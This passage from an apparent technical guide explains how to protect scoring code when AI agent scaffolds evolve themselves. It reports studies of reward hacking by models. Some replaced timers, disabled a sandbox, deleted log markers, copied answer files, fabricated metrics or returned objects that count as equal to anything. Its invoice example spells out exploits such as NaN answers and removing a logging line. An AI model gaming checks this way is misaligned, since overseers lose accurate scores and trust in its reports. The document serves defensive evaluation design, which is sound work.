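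*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines the same problem with 11 models and three methods for evolving scaffolds. It divides each gain into overfitting to the benchmark, the effect of extra computation, and a remainder that might carry over to other tasks. In 21 settings with statistically significant gains on the search tasks, overfitting and extra computation explained a large share of the improvement. Using separate validation tasks to choose scaffold versions was not enough to prevent overfitting.

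Other studies report gains that do carry over to held-out tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports that evolved scaffolds improved held-out results on all seven benchmarks, by up to 15.4 points, with the model unchanged. *RRSI* (2026) presents a method designed to limit overfitting. It raised scores by up to 6.0 points on the tasks that guided the search and improved results on all six held-out sets, with gains of up to 4.3 points on unfamiliar types of task.

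The variety of tasks used in the search may help explain these differences. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), researchers evolved a scaffold on just three tasks about optimizing computer systems. The scaffold improved most on those three tasks and less on similar ones, and it showed no clear gain on unrelated types of task.

AIDE² used a broader mix of tasks, and its final agent outperformed the original on four outside benchmarks with the same limits on cost or number of steps. On ALE-Bench, the average score rose from 1536 for the original to 1790 for the final agent, while the human-designed agent scored 1511. Neither extra spending nor lucky selection can explain that gain, since the limits were the same and the loop did not use the outside benchmarks to choose which agent to keep. But the gain depended on the base model. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the final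 agent was not clearly better than the original when both used Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested there.

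## Keeping the scoring code out of reach

The protections in this section are separate processes, file permissions, clean copies and logs, all of which are ordinary software practice. They stop a candidate from tampering with its score, but not from exploiting a weak test. *BenchShield* (2026) argues that the protected area must include every component that helps to produce a score, not only the final scorer, and proposes checking that boundary automatically. A builder can do a simple version by hand by tracing one stored score back through every file and process that affected it and checking whether the candidate could have changed any of them.

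### The steps in order

Later steps rely on earlier ones. For example, protecting the records achieves little if the candidate shares a process with the program that writes them.

1. Run each candidate in a separate process that returns only its answers. This prevents a candidate from altering the scorer in memory. The outer loop should start a fresh container, pass in the questions and read back plain text or JSON. Python's pickle format is unsafe here, because loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. The cost is a short delay at each start, plus extra work when the answer is itself a program. The scorer then has to run that program in another container and compare its outputs from outside.

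2. Keep the scoring code and test answers out of the candidate's file system. This prevents both editing and copying. In the protected version of the tasks used by Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent gets a read-only task folder, an output folder that is the only place the grader looks, and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. Coding tasks need more cleaning, because a project's version history may contain the solution. The developers of *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a language model, clean that history and block attempts to fetch existing solutions. The main cost is preparing every task. A scaffold also needs a connection to its base model, so the outer loop should allow that connection and no other.

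3. Have the outer loop, not the candidate, write the records that scoring reads. This prevents missing or false entries, such as the log markers that node 114 removed. If the score depends on tool use, a service outside the candidate should run the tools and log each call. Candidates can still keep notes, as long as no score depends on them. The cost is flexibility, since a candidate can't add a tool without going through the service.

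4. Enforce time and call limits where the candidate cannot replace them. STOP's improvers dropped limits written in their prompts. A gateway, a small program between the candidate and the base model, can hold the access key, fix the choice of model and refuse calls once the budget runs out. AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, has a dollar budget for each task that covers both model use and the cost of running solutions. The clock belongs outside too. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the time function to trick a scoring program. The gateway is one more component to maintain, and a tight limit can penalize good but slow candidates.

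5. Check the type and range of every answer and score. This catches accidents like STOP's array-shape error. It also catches a trick that Zhong and colleagues observed, in which a model returns an object that counts as equal to anything. In Python, `isinstance(answer, int)` can let such an object through, while `type(answer) is int` rejects it. Missing answers should count as wrong, so that a candidate cannot raise its average by crashing on hard tasks. An impossible score should stop the run. The cost is that a faulty check can reject good candidates.

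6. Rescore the chosen candidate from a clean copy. Load its saved code into a new container, restore the original tests and scoring code, and run it again. This removes any help from cached answers, leftover files or changes in memory. It costs one more evaluation. Small differences between the two scores are normal, but someone should explain a large drop before the candidate becomes a parent. This is also a good time to read its edits. An automated auditor can help, although many of its flags may be wrong.

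7. Use the held-out test once, after the search has ended and the choice is final. If people look at the result and then change the system, the test has become part of the search. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, cite an attack that climbed a public leaderboard by querying the same test repeatedly. The cost is that these tasks can't guide the search, and a second attempt needs new ones.

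The center of such an outer loop is short:

```
answers = run_in_container(candidate, questions, gateway, max_seconds=300)
check_types(answers)
score = grade(answers, correct_answers)
archive.write(candidate.id, score)
```

Only the first line runs any of the candidate's code, and it does so in the container.

### Which steps have experimental support

RewardHackingAgents, by Atinafu and Cohen, is the most direct experiment on locking the evaluator. Agents had to improve one of three machine-learning programs, which predicted credit risk, classified small images or judged the sentiment of sentences. In each episode, an agent received a fresh folder and proposed edits, and the system then trained and evaluated the resulting model.

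Atinafu and Cohen compared four levels of protection, using both their scripted attacker and ordinary agents told only to improve the metric.

| Protection | Attacker altered the score | Attacker read test data during training | Ordinary agents compromised the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring from a clean external copy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
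| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both language models, TinyLlama and Qwen. For each model and level of protection, the attacker ran 120 episodes and the ordinary agents ran 240.

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so scoring from a clean copy was enough to stop them. This doesn't justify leaving the answers readable, because both models were small and more capable models do look for them. In one run Thaman describes, o3 listed the files in its task folder, found one containing precomputed answers and copied them. This took two tool calls, while an honest solution took about eight. When Thaman removed the file, the agent solved the task honestly.

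Atinafu and Cohen first measured the overhead with a control agent that made no edits. Adding both protections increased its median running time by about 2%. With ordinary agents, scoring from a clean copy increased running time by roughly 25–31%, with or without the block on test data, while the block alone added only a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the additional evaluations and checks that the agents' edits triggered.

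A mismatch between the reported score and the reference score does not prove tampering. Without protection, the two scores differed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, even though the control agent had changed nothing.

Thaman tested a wider set of protections with 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The unprotected version kept grading scripts and extra files in the agent's workspace, as is common practice.

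| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% |
| Checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Unneeded files removed | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

No single measure removed half of the exploits. All four together removed most of them and barely changed the share of tasks that agents solved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Exploits were more common on harder versions of the tasks for all 13 models, including two Claude models that had none on the standard versions, so a low exploit rate on easy tasks is a weak argument for skipping protections.

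These experiments support separate scoring, hidden files and clean copies. They also support strict parsing, but Thaman tested it only together with other changes, so its separate effect is unknown. The recommendation to move records and limits out of reach is based on engineering judgement and the failures in STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Rescoring only the winner is also a judgement, meant to save computation; Atinafu and Cohen used the clean copy in every episode. The case for a single held-out test is mainly statistical. Neither experiment let edits accumulate over many rounds, so the benefit of these steps in a self-improving system could be larger or smaller.

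### How much of the score to reveal

STOP produced non-trivial improvements more often when the model could read the utility's source code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cheated more often when they could read the functions that checked for invented tool calls. Neither paper gives figures for these effects, so readers can't compare their sizes.

The findings are compatible because the two pieces of code did different jobs. STOP's utility measured how well a program predicted labels. By reading it, the model could learn what to aim for, and unless it exploited a bug, it could score higher only by predicting better. The other check tested for a sign of the problem, which was easier to remove than the problem itself.

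Zhong and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with coding tests. They altered tests to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, but it did not stop them from writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

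A reasonable default is to show the system the goal, the answer format, the limits and its scores on a set of practice tasks. The tasks used for selection, their answers and any code that checks for cheating should stay hidden. AIDE² follows much of this pattern with its public and private scores. No experiment has tested this exact division, so a builder could run short searches with different descriptions of the scoring and compare the results on fresh tasks.

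Hiding weak scoring code is a poor substitute for fixing it. In one of Thaman's tasks, a checker looked for three metrics and a model file but never opened the file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, made up plausible metrics and submitted an empty file. The grader caught this by recomputing the results on hidden data, whereas hiding the checker would only have made the shortcut harder to find.

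### Instructions compared with enforcement

GPT-4 switched off STOP's sandbox about as often with a warning as without one, and node 114 removed log markers it had been instructed to leave alone. Other experiments show that instructions can work very well in one setting and hardly at all in another.

With loose instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short programming problems that Zhong and colleagues had made impossible. That fell to 1% when strict instructions told it to stop and report faulty tests. On larger software projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

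Letting the agent end a task by flagging it for a person often helped more. With this option on the larger projects, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A self-improving system could offer the same option, but the outer loop should keep flagged tasks in the average so that a candidate can't raise its score by flagging everything difficult.

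Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on new data. A written rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no measurable difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that some hacking continued in three puzzle games when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

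Even a 1% rate adds up over a long search, and a rewrite can remove an instruction stored in the scaffold's own prompt, as happened with STOP's limits.

But protecting the scoring code cannot block every shortcut. The evaluator in BAITBENCH was read-only in every run. In one task, the training and public test data included records from the same sources, such as the same user or device. An agent could predict a test value by averaging that source's training values, using only files it had permission to read. The held-out data came from new sources, so this shortcut gave no advantage there.

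Builders should therefore enforce every rule they can with permissions, limits or checks, and use instructions for the rest. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another language model, describes combining technical safeguards against leaked solutions with explicit instructions not to retrieve them. Builders can then use fresh data to check whether the instructions worked.

### Checking an imaginary design

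Suppose a team wants to improve a scaffold that reads invoices and returns the amount owed. The outer loop scores each candidate on 200 invoices and saves another 100 for the final test. The score is accuracy minus 0.01 for each model call the candidate makes per invoice. The team has put each candidate in a container and believes the score is safe.

| Part of the score | The team's design | Problem | Change |
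|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Outside the container; marks an amount wrong if it is off by more than one cent | An answer of NaN, short for "not a number", always counts as right | Accept only ordinary, finite numbers |
| Test data and answers | Invoices and correct amounts are in the same readable folder | A candidate can copy the answers | Put only the invoices in the container |
| Records | The candidate logs its own model calls | Deleting the logging line raises the score | Count calls at the gateway |
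| Time and model use | A settings file in the scaffold names the model and allows ten calls per invoice | A candidate can change the model or the limit | Set both at the gateway, and have the outer loop stop slow runs |
| Selection rule | The outer loop keeps the highest scorer, including the parent | Out of reach, but a lucky candidate can win | Rescore the winner from a clean copy, on additional invoices |

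The code never marks a NaN answer wrong, because any comparison like "NaN is greater than 0.01" is false. A program that returned NaN for every invoice would have 100% accuracy. Sending the answers as JSON would not prevent this, because Python's standard JSON reader accepts NaN by default.

The logging problem is less dramatic. A candidate that is right 80% of the time and makes eight calls per invoice should score 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. If a rewrite drops the logging line, the same candidate scores 0.80. That gain is believable, so the team could easily miss the error.

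After making these changes, the team should rescore the old candidates before continuing, because some of the scores in its archive may come from the faults it has just fixed.

### What to look for in a self-improvement paper

- Which files could the system change while it was running, whatever its prompt told it?
- Did the main result come from tasks that played no part in choosing the winner, and did the researchers use those tasks only once?
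- How many candidates did they compare, and on how many tasks? Many candidates and few tasks make a lucky winner more likely.
- Did the first and last versions have the same base model, time limit and number of model calls?
- How well does the original scaffold do if it spends the same budget on repeated attempts?
- How many complete runs were there, and does the paper include the ones that failed?
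- Did anyone read the winning scaffold's code and logs, and can readers inspect them too?
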